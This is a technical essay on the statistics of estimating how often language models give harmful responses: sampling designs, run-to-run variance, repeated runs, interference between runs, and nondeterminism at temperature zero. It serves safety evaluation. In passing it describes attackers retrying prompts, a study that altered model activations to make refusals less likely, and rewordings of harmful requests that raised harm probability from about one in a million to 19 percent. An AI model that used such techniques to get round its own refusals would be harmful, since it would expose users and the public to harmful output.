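Wu and colleagues list safety teams among the intended users of FAQ, but all their tests measured accuracy. Accuracies on that leaderboard are far higher than the harm rates of a well-defended chatbot. *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) reports accuracies of 10 to 59 percent for 470 of the models in the larger bank, and 25 to 75 percent on the main benchmark in the smaller bank.

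In principle, the gains can persist when harm is rare. Suppose the harm rate is about 0.5 percent, and the evaluator can correctly identify 40 prompts with a 20 percent chance of harm, leaving 1,960 with a 0.1 percent chance. Uniform sampling then needs about 3.3 times as many runs as the best choice of q to reach the same variance. Achieving this gain requires a history with enough harmful responses to learn from, and a new model that fails on the same sort of prompts as the old ones. The second condition may well not hold, because developers train new models to stop failing on the prompts on which earlier models failed.

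In the worst case, this method does much worse than uniform sampling. Suppose the pool of 2,000 contains ten harmful prompts that all look safe enough to get the minimum q of 0.05/2,000. In 400 draws, there is about a 90 percent chance that the evaluator finds none of them. The estimated harm rate is then close to zero, with a very small margin of error. Otherwise the evaluator usually finds one, and that response adds 5 percentage points to the estimate. The estimate still averages to the correct 0.5 percent over all possible samples, as in the elephant example, but a nominal 95 percent interval would miss the true rate most of the time.

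One harmful prompt in 20 at the minimum sampling probability is enough to wipe out the gain, because that prompt adds as much variance as all 20 would under uniform sampling. The evaluator can limit the damage by raising the minimum, though this also reduces the possible gain. If half of all draws are uniform, no prompt can count more than twice as much as it would under uniform sampling, so the variance can at most about double.

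At very low rates, the most important question is how much harm there could be among prompts that nobody suspects, and no choice of q helps much to answer it. For a simple random sample of 400 with no harmful responses, the exact upper limit was 13 prompts, or 0.65 percent of the pool. If the evaluator instead runs all 200 suspicious prompts and 200 of the other 1,800, and again finds no harm, the upper limit is 25 prompts, or 1.25 percent. The limit nearly doubles because the evaluator has run fewer of the prompts where unexpected harm could be.

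## Allowing for outputs that differ from run to run

The intervals so far treat each prompt's outcome as fixed, which suits the recorded rate. If the evaluator ran the same 400 prompts again, the count of harmful outputs would probably differ, and an interval for the expected rate also has to allow for that variation. *Design-Based Inference under Random Potential Outcomes* (2025) makes the same distinction for experiments, between one realised set of outcomes and an average over the randomness that produced them.

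Run-to-run variation is large enough to matter in safety tests. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models, five times at each of four temperatures, and had a judge label every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. At temperature 1, between 13 and 24 percent of the prompts got more than one label over their five runs, depending on the model. Even at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next word, 5 to 12 percent did. Larsen attributes the variation at temperature 0 mostly to rounding differences in the graphics chips, plus some inconsistency in the judge.

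### Two variances

Let p be the probability that a prompt produces a harmful response on one run. Suppose the evaluator draws n of the N prompts without replacement and runs each one once. The result for a prompt is y = p + e, where y is 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it is safe, and e is the random deviation from p on that run. If p is 0.4, e is 0.6 when the response is harmful and −0.4 when it is safe. The mean of e is zero, and its variance is p(1 − p).

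The sample rate is then the average of the sampled p's plus the average of the sampled e's. The p's are fixed numbers attached to the prompts, so the variance of their average is (1 − n/N)S²/n, as before, except that S² is now the variance of p across the pool. If the runs are independent of one another, the variance of the average e is W/n, where W is the run variance, the pool average of p(1 − p). The two parts don't interact, because e averages zero whichever prompt the evaluator drew. The total variance is

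(1 − n/N)S²/n + W/n.

Knottnerus (2011), in *Simple derivations of variance formulas in two-stage simple random sampling*, derives the general version, in which a survey draws clusters and then a few units from each. Here the prompts are the clusters and the runs are the units. The pool of prompts is finite, but the model can be run on each prompt any number of times, so the second term has no finite population correction.

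Suppose a pool has 1,000 prompts. The model never responds harmfully to 950 of them and responds harmfully 40 percent of the time to each of the other 50, so the expected rate is 2 percent. The average within-prompt variance, W, is 50 × 0.4 × 0.6/1,000, or 0.0120, and the variance of the harm rates across prompts, S², is 0.0076. For a sample of 500 prompts, the variance of the estimated rate is 0.5 × 0.0076/500 + 0.0120/500, which gives a standard error of 0.56 percentage points.

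The evaluator sees only whether each response is harmful or safe, not the p's. The variance of those responses, s², equals S² + W on average. Putting s² into the usual formula with the finite population correction therefore gives (1 − n/N)(S² + W)/n on average. This is too small by W/N, because the correction also shrinks the run variance, which would remain even if the evaluator ran the whole pool. Leaving the correction out gives (S² + W)/n, which is too large by S²/N.

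| Prompts run once each | With the correction | True standard error | Without the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.33 | 1.37 | 1.40 |
| 500 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

With a sample of 100 prompts from the pool of 1,000, it hardly matters whether the interval uses the finite population correction. With 500, a nominal 95 percent interval would have about 88 percent coverage with the correction and 97 percent without it, if the count of harmful outputs were roughly normal. With all 1,000, the corrected interval has zero width, even though a second run of the whole pool would probably give a harm rate a few tenths of a percentage point higher or lower.

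Survey statisticians studied this problem long before language models existed, because people also give different answers when asked twice. Biemer's *Simple Response Variance* starts from a 1964 model by Hansen, Hurwitz and Pritzker, in which the simple response variance is closely analogous to W. Statisticians measure it by interviewing some people a second time. In a report for the US Census Bureau, Wolter (1987) cites an earlier result that when responses contain errors, a variance estimator that is unbiased for the sampling variance is generally biased for the total variance. This bias corresponds to the shortfall of W/N.

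### What one run per prompt can't show

The evaluator would like to estimate S² and W separately and use each correctly in the variance formula, but one run per prompt doesn't allow this. Consider two pools of 1,000 prompts, each with an expected harm rate of 2 percent. In the first, 20 prompts always get a harmful response and the rest never do, so W is zero. In the second, every prompt has a 2 percent chance of a harmful response, so S² is zero.

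A sample of 500 contains 10 harmful responses about 18 percent of the time with the first pool and 13 percent with the second. Yet the true standard error is 0.44 percentage points for the first pool and 0.63 for the second, because the count would vary more with the second pool if the evaluator repeated the whole exercise. The evaluator can't estimate that variation from a single count.

Any real pool falls between these two extremes. The formula needs the correction when all the variation is between prompts and is right without it when all the variation is between runs. An evaluator who has one run per prompt and wants the expected rate should leave the correction out. The standard error will then be too large on average, but by no more than the gap between the two formulas, which is negligible for a small sample from a large pool.

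### Running some prompts again

With k runs of each sampled prompt, the variance becomes (1 − n/N)S²/n + W/(nk), and the evaluator can estimate it. Let p̂ be the share of a prompt's k runs that were harmful. The estimated harm rate is the average of the p̂'s, and Knottnerus's unbiased estimator of its variance becomes

(1 − n/N)s²/n + w/N,

where s² is now the variance of the p̂'s over the sampled prompts and w is the average of p̂(1 − p̂)/(k − 1). The second term puts back what the finite population correction wrongly removes. With k = 1 it is zero divided by zero.

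Suppose the evaluator runs 500 of the 1,000 prompts twice. Four prompts get two harmful responses, 12 get one, and 484 get none. The estimated harm rate is 2 percent, since 20 of the 1,000 responses are harmful. The variance of the p̂'s is 0.0136, and w is 12 × 0.25/500, or 0.0060. The estimated variance is 0.5 × 0.0136/500 + 0.0060/1,000, which gives a standard error of 0.44 percentage points, compared with 0.37 without the last term.

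The evaluator would have gotten a more precise estimate by spreading those 1,000 runs over the whole pool. Running every prompt once gives a standard error of 0.35 points. For a fixed number of runs, the W term is the same however the evaluator divides them among prompts, while the S² term falls as the number of prompts grows. So extra runs should go to new prompts until every prompt in the pool has been used, unless new prompts cost more.

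Setting up a new prompt often costs more than running an existing one again. An agent test, for example, may need someone to build a fake company network before the first run, but further runs are then nearly free. The textbook chapter *Two-stage cluster random sampling* gives the best number of runs per prompt when each prompt costs c₁ to set up and each run costs c₂. In the notation used here, that number is √(W/S²) × √(c₁/c₂). For the pool of 1,000, the first factor is about 1.26. If setting up a prompt costs four times as much as running it, the formula gives about 2.5, so each prompt should be run two or three times.

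Repeats can also be used to estimate W, and a random subset of the prompts is enough. Two independent runs of a prompt disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so half the share of prompts whose runs disagree is an unbiased estimate of W. If the evaluator runs all 1,000 prompts once and then repeats 200 chosen at random, about five should disagree. The estimate of W would then be about 0.0125, but it would be imprecise because it rests on so few disagreements. The evaluator has to choose the 200 without looking at the first results, because repeating only the prompts that failed would greatly overestimate W.

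Larsen goes further and calls single-run testing insufficient, recommending three runs per prompt at low temperatures and more at high ones. For one model, a single response at temperature 1 matched the verdict from many responses only 90 percent of the time. But this advice is for evaluators who need a verdict on every prompt. If the aim is to estimate the pool's harm rate, W/n already includes the error from misjudging individual prompts, and an evaluator who can afford three times as many runs should usually test three times as many prompts.

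Repeated runs can also make a confidence interval less reliable if the evaluator combines them badly. Engineers at the job-search company Indeed simulated a classifier that was right 70 percent of the time, with 200 inputs and five runs per input, and compared several bootstrap intervals.

| What the bootstrap resamples | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval | Width in points |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, keeping all five runs of each | 95.2% | 5.9 |
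| Inputs, then runs within each input | 98.9% | 7.8 |
| Inputs, using the most common label of the five | 0.0% | 8.9 |

The last method fails because a majority vote is a different system from a single run, with a different accuracy. In the pool of 1,000, a vote over three runs would turn a 40 percent chance of harm into a 35 percent chance, lowering the measured rate from 2 to 1.76 percent. As the number of runs increased, the measured rate would approach zero, but users would still get harmful responses to those 50 prompts 40 percent of the time.

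Indeed recommends the first method and assumes that the inputs are an iid sample, not the whole population. For a fixed pool, that bootstrap overstates the variance by S²/N because it leaves out the finite population correction.

Repeated runs help most when comparing two versions of a model. If both versions run on the same prompts, differences in prompt difficulty largely cancel, but run-to-run variation remains because each version's outputs vary independently. The variance of the difference is (1 − n/N)S²/n + (W_old + W_new)/n, where S² is now the variance of the change in p. Suppose the new version lowers the chance of harm on the 50 bad prompts from 40 to 30 percent. With 500 prompts run once by each version, the standard error of the difference is 0.67 points, larger than the true improvement of 0.5 points, and 99 percent of the variance comes from run-to-run variation. With ten runs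 per prompt, the standard error falls to 0.22 points.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares every pair of models in a large collection on ordinary benchmarks and also finds that, for most pairs, run-to-run noise exceeds the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a paired test with single runs can detect a difference between two typical models if it is at least about 8 points. Averaging the runs lowers that threshold to 2 to 4 points. Wang usually wants to generalize beyond the questions, but grants that someone who cares only about a specific set needs to measure only the run-to-run noise.

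### A count that is exactly binomial

These formulas all give plus-or-minus intervals, which are unreliable when harm is rare. For a fixed table of outcomes, the evaluator could use the hypergeometric distribution instead, but with random outputs the count isn't hypergeometric, and its distribution depends on all the unknown p's. A small change to the sampling design solves this problem.

The evaluator draws a prompt at random from all N, runs it, puts it back, and repeats this n times. A prompt that comes up twice gets a second, fresh run. On every draw, each prompt has a 1/N chance of selection and then a chance p of a harmful response, so the chance that the draw ends in harm is

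(p₁ + … + p_N)/N,

which is exactly the expected rate. It is the same for every draw, and the draws are independent provided that the runs are. The number of harmful responses therefore has an exact binomial distribution, whatever the p's may be.

The Clopper-Pearson interval assumes independent draws, and the evaluator's sampling makes them independent, so the interval is valid by design. The 95 percent interval has at least 95 percent coverage for every possible set of p's, even when the pool is full of near-duplicates. With 10 harmful responses in 500 draws, it runs from 0.96 to 3.65 percent.

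In the design above, each run uses its own randomly drawn prompt, so it is correct to count each run as a separate observation. Zhou and colleagues advise never pooling runs to compute an interval, but their advice concerns planned repeats of the same problem.

Drawing prompts with replacement loses some precision. In 500 draws from 1,000 prompts, only about 394 different prompts come up. The standard error is 0.63 points, compared with 0.56 for 500 different prompts, and it would take about 620 draws to bring it down to 0.56. If the pool is much larger than the sample, repeats are rare and almost no precision is lost.

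A prompt that is drawn more than once needs a fresh run each time. Copying the first result saves money, but the draws then share the same random variation in the model's output. In the example, copying raises the true standard error for the expected rate to 0.72 points, while the Clopper-Pearson interval doesn't change. A cache in the testing software could also reuse results without anyone noticing.

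If each draw gets several runs, the count of harmful runs is no longer binomial, but the variance is still easy to estimate. The evaluator averages the results for each draw, calculates the variance of those averages, and divides it by the number of draws. This requires neither W nor the size of the pool. *Two-stage cluster random sampling* tests this rule on soil organic matter in a Dutch district, using four random squares with ten random points in each. Over 10,000 repetitions, the estimated variance averaged 182.5, and the actual variance was 179.6.

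If an evaluator has already run every prompt in the pool once, the number of harmful outputs varies less than a binomial count with the same average, because the prompts have different probabilities of producing a harmful output. Ye uses Wassily Hoeffding's 1956 theorem to show that exact binomial tests remain valid for such counts under a mild condition. Clopper-Pearson intervals are then conservative, and they become more so as the differences between prompts grow.

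### Fixing the runs in advance

So far the probability has come from both the evaluator's draw of prompts and the model's own randomness. Using the model's randomness requires assuming that its runs are independent. Cheng and colleagues show how to avoid this assumption.

The evaluator plans a grid, with a row for each task and a column for each run, and fixes the model version, settings and random seed for every cell. The main example has 880 programming tasks with five runs each, or 4,400 cells. The target is the average over the whole grid. The grid is again a fixed table of potential outcomes, so all the randomness comes from which cells are chosen.

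The simplest design, which Cheng and colleagues use as their baseline, draws cells at random without replacement from the pool of 4,400 and uses the exact hypergeometric interval. In their own design, they run one random cell for each of the 880 tasks and a second cell for 220 randomly chosen tasks. They choose all 1,100 runs before anyone sees a result.

Covering every task makes the estimate much better, because differences between tasks no longer add to the error, but it doesn't by itself give a narrow interval. Suppose the evaluator runs one cell per task and 42 percent succeed. If all five runs of each task would agree, the grid's average is exactly 42 percent. If every task instead succeeds on exactly two of its five runs, the grid's average is 40 percent, and a result of 42 percent could easily occur by chance. One run per task can't distinguish these cases, so a valid interval has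 to include both figures.

Cheng and colleagues prove a version of this for every possible method. If an evaluator runs one random cell per task, then for any interval with guaranteed coverage there is some grid where all the runs of each task agree, making the estimate exactly right, but the interval is still wide. When the grid has five runs per task and M tasks, the interval's average width is at least about 0.29/√M for large M, which is about one percentage point for 880 tasks. No formula can avoid this, because observing one run per task gives no information about whether that task's runs agree.

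A few repeats supply it. The Audit interval, the simplest of their methods, works as follows for M tasks, L planned runs of each, and t tasks that get a second run:

1. Average the results within each task and then across tasks. This is the estimate.
2. Count d, the number of repeated tasks whose two runs disagree.
3. Find U, an upper confidence limit for the expected number of disagreements. At the 95 percent level, U is 3.7 if d is zero and 22.6 if d is 11.
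4. Set V = (L − 1)U/(2LMt), or 1/(4M) if that is smaller. This is an upper limit on the variance of the estimate.
5. With x = ln 80 (about 4.38) and a = (L − 1)x/(3LM), report the estimate plus or minus a + √(2Vx + a²).

The last step applies Bernstein's inequality, which bounds how far a sum of independent terms can differ from its mean, given their variance. The terms are independent because the evaluator chooses a run at random separately within each task, so this step needs no assumption about the model. With 880 tasks and 220 repeats, the margin is 0.96 points if no pair disagrees and 2.2 points if 11 pairs do. Without repeats, the guaranteed interval that Cheng and colleagues use has a margin of 4.6 points.

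They tested the design by replaying recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, for 16 models and settings. They used a more refined interval called Joint, which bounds the error and the number of disagreements together. With 1,100 runs, Joint was narrower on average than the exact interval from random cells in 15 of the 16 cases, with a median reduction of 30.6 percent. The squared error of the estimate fell by a median of 87 percent. Joint's coverage was between 99.2 and 100 percent in all the replays, so it could in principle be narrower.

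LiveCodeBench suits Joint, since all five runs agreed on about 89 percent of the tasks in the median case. Joint did poorly elsewhere: its intervals were narrower than the baseline's in only 27 of 528 conditions when each cell was a series of up to 1,000 attempts at a problem, and in 6 of 144 for coding agents with up to two attempts. On LiveCodeBench, skipping some tasks to allow more repeats of the others gave wider intervals than the baseline in every case.

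The Audit interval also works poorly for rare harms. With 880 prompts and 220 repeats, its margin can't fall below 0.96 percentage points, however low the harm rate. At a rate of 1 percent, 1,100 random cells from the same grid have a margin of about 0.5 points, because the hypergeometric interval narrows as the rate approaches zero. The Joint interval is narrower than Audit, but Cheng and colleagues didn't test either on harmful responses. Random cells are a good starting point for an evaluator who expects a rate of a few percent or less.

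The grid's average also depends on the seeds used for its 4,400 runs, so it can differ from the expected rate. To cover the expected rate, Cheng and colleagues widen the interval at both ends, which again requires assuming that runs are independent. Allowing a 2.5 percent chance of error for this step adds 2.2 points on each side, more than the original margin in many cases. The grid is most suitable when the quantity to report is defined by a fixed set of runs, such as a benchmark score that the developer has defined as the average of five seeded runs.

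### Which prompts can fail

Two pools with the same expected rate of 2 percent can pose very different risks. One might contain 20 prompts that always work for an attacker, while in the other any prompt works if the attacker tries it often enough. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs to know how the failure probability p is distributed over the pool, such as the share of prompts that fail at least half the time or the share that can fail at all.

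Ye gives intervals for such quantities when every prompt is run the same number of times. The method starts from the share of prompts with at least one harmful response, the share with at least two, and so on. Every possible distribution of p implies an expected value and a variance for each share. The method discards a distribution if any observed share is further from its expected value than the variance allows, then reports the lowest and highest values of the target among the remaining distributions. This reduces to a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly enough.

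Coverage is at least 95 percent for any number of runs, any number of prompts and any fixed set of p's. This guarantee also holds for all such targets at once, so an evaluator can choose which target to report after seeing the data.

The usual shortcut treats each prompt's observed share of harmful responses as if it were p and bootstraps over prompts. Ye tested this method in 135 simulated settings, and coverage was clearly below 95 percent in 41 of them. On resampled records from real models, the worst coverage was zero with 32 runs per problem, 2 percent with 128 and 70 percent with 512.

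Most of Ye's tests concern a score in which a problem counts fully if p is at least some threshold, such as 1 percent, and proportionally less below it. At that threshold, a problem with p at exactly 1 percent should count fully, but about 72 percent of the time it shows no successes in 32 runs, and the shortcut then counts it as zero. Every resample of the problems repeats the mistake. The expected rate avoids it because that rate is just an average of the p's, and a prompt's observed share equals p on average.

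The guarantee makes the intervals wider. In the simulations, the limits behind Ye's intervals failed in at most 0.2 percent of draws, when 5 percent would have been acceptable. With 128 runs on each of 1,022 real problem-and-model pairs, the interval for the score with a threshold of 1 percent was 14 points wide. A competing method, which is valid only in large samples and for one question at a time, gave an interval 10 points wide. Ye had set a criterion in advance for calling the new method narrower, and reports that the method did not meet it against this competitor.

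The data give only a lower limit on the share of prompts that can ever fail. One harmful response proves that a prompt's p is above zero, but no number of safe responses can prove that it is zero. A prompt with a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm gives 128 safe responses in a row 99 percent of the time. In Ye's example, which concerns success rather than harm, a small reasoning model solved 89 percent of 1,060 mathematics problems at least once in 128 tries. It can therefore solve at least 89 percent of them, but the interval for the share it would solve within 1,024 tries extends to 100 percent.

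This matters in practice because probabilities that small are common, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) find in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sent 313 plainly harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to five open models. For each request, they took a single greedy response, as at temperature 0, and then 10,000 random responses at temperature 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful response in one greedy run | Requests with at least one in 10,000 random runs |
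|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column is a lower limit of Ye's kind, at least if the judge is reliable. With 10,000 responses per request, even rare errors matter. A judge that wrongly flags one safe response in 10,000 would mark about 63 percent of requests as harmful for a model that never produces a harmful response.

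Such small probabilities hardly affect the expected rate. If 70 percent of the prompts in a pool each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, they would add 0.007 percentage points to the rate, and a test with one run per prompt would almost certainly miss them. These probabilities matter to someone who expects millions of requests, or who expects an attacker to try many times.

Measuring a probability of 1 in 10,000 by brute force takes tens of thousands of runs per prompt. Angell and colleagues reduce this number with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make it less likely to refuse, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful output by the original model's probability of producing it divided by the altered model's. If the altered model was 50 times as likely to produce a harmful output, that output counts as one fiftieth of a harmful response. This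 applies the Horvitz-Thompson idea to outputs instead of prompts. The method matched the brute-force estimates with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples, and could estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

The weights average out correctly, but the method needs access to the model's parameters, and its estimates come with no guaranteed interval. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) make that objection in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. For a single prompt, the Clopper-Pearson lower limit is zero until a harmful response turns up. Nazeri and colleagues instead search for harmful outputs and add up the probabilities that the model assigns to them. The sum can't exceed p however they search, so it is a lower limit with no sampling error. Averaging these limits over the pool, with zero for any prompt not searched, would also give a guaranteed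 lower limit for the expected rate. The method gives no upper limit, which a safety decision usually needs.

Even a perfect measurement of p applies to only one exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. When they asked Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the chance of a harmful response was about one in a million. For one of the rewrites, it was 19 percent. A few runs of that rewrite would probably have produced a harmful response, while ten thousand runs of the original would almost certainly have produced none.

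## Runs that influence one another and models that change during the test

Every formula so far assumes that a prompt's result doesn't depend on which other prompts the evaluator runs, or on when they run. In a survey of farms this is usually safe, because measuring one field doesn't change the size of the next. A language model that a company serves to the public can break the assumption in several ways:

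- The server processes requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can slightly change the arithmetic behind each answer.
- A cache may reuse work from an earlier prompt, or return a whole stored answer.
- A memory feature may carry information from one conversation into the next.
- A run of harmful requests may lead the provider to restrict the account, so that later prompts get refusals a new user wouldn't get.
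- The company may update the model, the system prompt or the filters halfway through the test.

The effect on the confidence interval depends on how errors in different runs are related. Independent noise in each run is part of the run variance W, and extra runs average it out. Interference between runs is worse, because a prompt's probability of producing a harmful response then depends on the rest of the test, so there is no single probability to estimate. A shared shock, such as a filter update that makes every response safer, shifts many runs in the same direction, and further runs under the same filter repeat the error.

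Batching can affect the evaluator's results in all of these ways. If other users' requests fill the batch, the effect is probably close to independent noise. If the evaluator's own prompts fill it, the runs interfere with one another. If batches grow every weekday afternoon, all the afternoon's runs may share a shock.

### Averaging over the design

Each prompt in the pool has one potential outcome if there is no interference, but interference can make that outcome depend on the whole test plan, meaning which prompts the evaluator runs and in what order. An evaluator who runs two of the five prompts A to E has 20 possible plans. Each prompt appears in eight of them, so the table of potential outcomes may need eight entries per prompt instead of one.

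Aronow and colleagues propose a target that still exists when runs interfere with one another. It is calculated by averaging each prompt's outcome over all the plans that include that prompt, weighted by the plans' probabilities under the design, and then averaging the results over the pool. Without interference, this equals the ordinary harm rate.

Suppose, as before, that B and D are the two harmful prompts in the pool of five. The provider also watches the account, and once either prompt has produced a harmful response, the model refuses the other. If the evaluator runs two prompts in random order, B is paired with D one time in four, and D comes first in half of those cases. B therefore produces a harmful response in seven-eighths of the plans that include it, and so does D. The design-averaged harm rate is (7/8 + 7/8)/5, or 35 percent.

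| Prompts run from one account, in random order | Design-averaged harm rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 30% |
| 4 | 25% |
| 5 | 20% |

Under the new definition, the sample rate is unbiased again. Its average over all 20 plans with two prompts is exactly 35 percent, and it remains unbiased under any other form of interference.

But the rate now depends partly on how the test is run. Users who each send one of these prompts from their own account would get harmful responses 40 percent of the time. Running more of the pool moves the evaluator's estimate further from that figure, although a larger sample normally brings an estimate closer to the true rate.

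The definition also doesn't guarantee a valid interval. Suppose half the prompts in a large pool would switch the account to a strict filter for the rest of the test if they came first. The harm rate is zero with the strict filter and 4 percent without it. The design-averaged rate is about 2 percent, and the estimate is unbiased for it. Yet a test of 1,000 prompts will give either zero or about 4 percent plus or minus 1.2 points, and nearly every such interval misses 2 percent. The results within one test don't show how different another test's results would have been.

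To recover the traditional results, Aronow and colleagues add an assumption they call no unmodeled revealable variation, or NURVA. In a survey, it requires each unit to have the same outcome in every plan the design could produce. The standard assumption, Donald Rubin's stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), requires the same outcome in every feasible plan, including plans the design could not produce. An evaluator who sends every prompt from a new account may satisfy NURVA but cannot learn how the model responds to accounts with fifty earlier requests, however much data that design produces.

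The gap can reverse a conclusion. In one of their examples, each member of a two-person household votes only if the other is treated. If a coin flip decides which one is treated, the treated person never votes and the untreated one always does, so the treatment appears to stop people voting. If the coin flip decides whether to treat both or neither, the treatment appears to make everyone vote. An evaluator who switches a safety filter on for a random half of an account's prompts could be misled in the same way about the effect of switching it on for all of them.

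### One shock, ten thousand runs

For a shared shock, the extra variance follows from the covariances between runs. Let e be a run's deviation from the prompt's long-run probability of harm. The average variance of the e's is W. Let ρ be the average covariance between two runs' deviations, divided by W. The sum of n deviations has n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, so the variance of their average is

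[nW + n(n − 1)ρW]/n² = W[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n.

The factor in brackets is the design effect from cluster sampling, with the whole test as a single cluster. If ρ is 0.01 and the evaluator makes 10,000 runs, the design effect is 1 + 9,999 × 0.01, or about 101, so those runs give about as much precision as 99 independent ones. As n grows, the variance falls toward ρW but never below it.

In the earlier pool of 1,000 prompts, 50 get a harmful response 40 percent of the time, so the harm rate is 2 percent and W is 0.0120. If the evaluator runs every prompt ten times and the runs are independent, the standard error is 0.11 percentage points. With ρ at 0.01, it rises to 1.1 points, more than half the harm rate.

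For a rare harm, even a correlation of 0.01 means large swings in the harm rate. It would arise here if the harm rate were 0.9 percent on half of all days and 3.1 percent on the others. An evaluator who makes all 10,000 runs on one day gets consistent results, computes a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, and cannot detect the variation between days.

In their study of repeated runs, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their variance formulas assume independent runs, and that caching or a change in the provider's service would violate this assumption. They submitted the five runs of each problem in the same batch job and don't know the order in which the provider processed them, so they couldn't check for drift.

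Few studies have measured ρ directly, but Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, provide data for estimating it. They sent one physics question to a fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours for about three months, and scored 6,930 answers on a scale from 0 to 1. In their frequency analysis, daily and weekly cycles accounted for 20.3 percent of the variance of the ten-run averages, with a peak-to-peak swing of 0.139 in the score. They recommend spreading data collection evenly over one or more whole weeks.

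The evidence for these cycles is weaker than it looks. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten independent answers would have a variance of about 0.0068. The published figures imply a variance of about 0.0069 for the averages. That puts ρ near 0.002, and with some 700 time points the estimate isn't clearly different from zero. Pure noise also produces peaks in a frequency analysis. Tschisgale and Wulff tested each of nearly 90 frequencies at the 5 percent level and describe no correction for testing so many, so about four should have passed by chance, and six passed in total.

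Still, three months of queries were too few to rule out a correlation that matters for a large test. The same data are compatible with a ρ of about 0.01, and even a ρ of 0.002 would multiply the variance of a 10,000-run test on one occasion by 21.

*Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran GPT-4.1 on a data-analysis task over five days, including a weekend, and found fairly stable average results, although responses came faster on the weekend. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) analysed a year of requests to a model-serving platform and found that traffic was highest on weekday afternoons and evenings (UTC) and lower overnight and on weekends. It is not known whether these traffic patterns affect harm rates, but an evaluator can guard against that possibility with little effort.

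### Different answers at temperature zero

Larsen found that answers vary even at temperature 0 and attributed most of the variation to rounding, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits gets 100 from (100 + 0.4) + 0.4, but 101 from 100 + (0.4 + 0.4).

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, attributes different results for the same request to changes in batch size. The calculations are repeatable for a given batch. But to keep the chip busy, the software divides up sums differently when the batch size changes, and that size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. Many people had instead blamed graphics chips for adding numbers in an unpredictable order. The company calls a calculation batch-invariant if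 each request gets the same result whatever the batch.

The rounding differences are tiny and usually harmless, but they can swap the order of two candidate words that are almost equally likely. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared responses from Llama-3.1-8B with and without changing batches. The first few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) were often identical, but the texts diverged quickly after the first mismatch.

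Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

Other measurements show how much the problem varies between systems:

- Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times each on eight tasks. Accuracy differed between runs by up to 15 percent. On college mathematics, GPT-4o gave the same answer all ten times to only half the questions. A small Llama model on their own machines, without the usual speed optimizations, gave identical results every time.
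- *The Great Pretender* (2026) also sent each of its prompts ten times. Responses from Claude Haiku 4.5 matched exactly 98.5 percent of the time, and those from Claude Sonnet 4.6 58.5 percent of the time.
- Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested models under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 points on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, and 1.04 points on the 500 problems of MATH500. With 32-bit arithmetic, these fell to 0 and 0.12 points.

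The spread is smaller on MATH500 than on AIME, which suggests that rounding acts mostly as independent noise that averages out over more problems, although the AIME problems are also harder. Most changes of wording don't turn a safe response into a harmful one.

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, measured how often changing the batch alters the safety verdict itself. With three small models at temperature 0, it altered 0.51 percent of the automatic safety labels. Kadadekar read 63 of the changed cases and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour, which lowers the rate to about 0.16 percent. In a wider set of 15 models, the uncorrected rate ranged from zero to 2.39 percent.

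Changes in opposite directions offset each other in a harm rate. Across the 15 models, 159 responses switched from compliance to refusal and 81 switched the other way. Even if every change went the same way, changing 0.16 percent of labels could move a harm rate by at most 0.16 percentage points. That is small compared with a rate of 3 percent but would matter a great deal for a rate of 0.1 percent.

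Kadadekar also looked for interference by varying which other requests shared the batch, and found no overall effect, but the test could reliably detect only a shift of 4.7 points or more, which is larger than the harm rate of many deployed models. Of the 31 verdicts that changed, 28 changed toward compliance. Kadadekar could use the server's records to confirm a shared batch in only 22.1 percent of cases, so the test could easily have missed a small effect.

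### Paying for repeatable answers

Thinking Machines Lab removed the dependence on batch size by rewriting the calculations to add numbers in a fixed order. All 1,000 responses about Feynman were then identical. Kadadekar tested batch-invariant calculations on 55 cases in which the verdict had changed before. The verdict changed again in 22 cases with standard software and in none with the batch-invariant version.

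A fixed order of addition slows inference because it can't adapt to the size of the batch. In Thinking Machines Lab's demonstration, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after some improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34 percent for SGLang, a widely used serving program. SGLang's deterministic mode also accepts a seed for each request, so an evaluator can repeat runs above temperature 0. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, that program, which is also popular, offers a similar setting on certain NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips.

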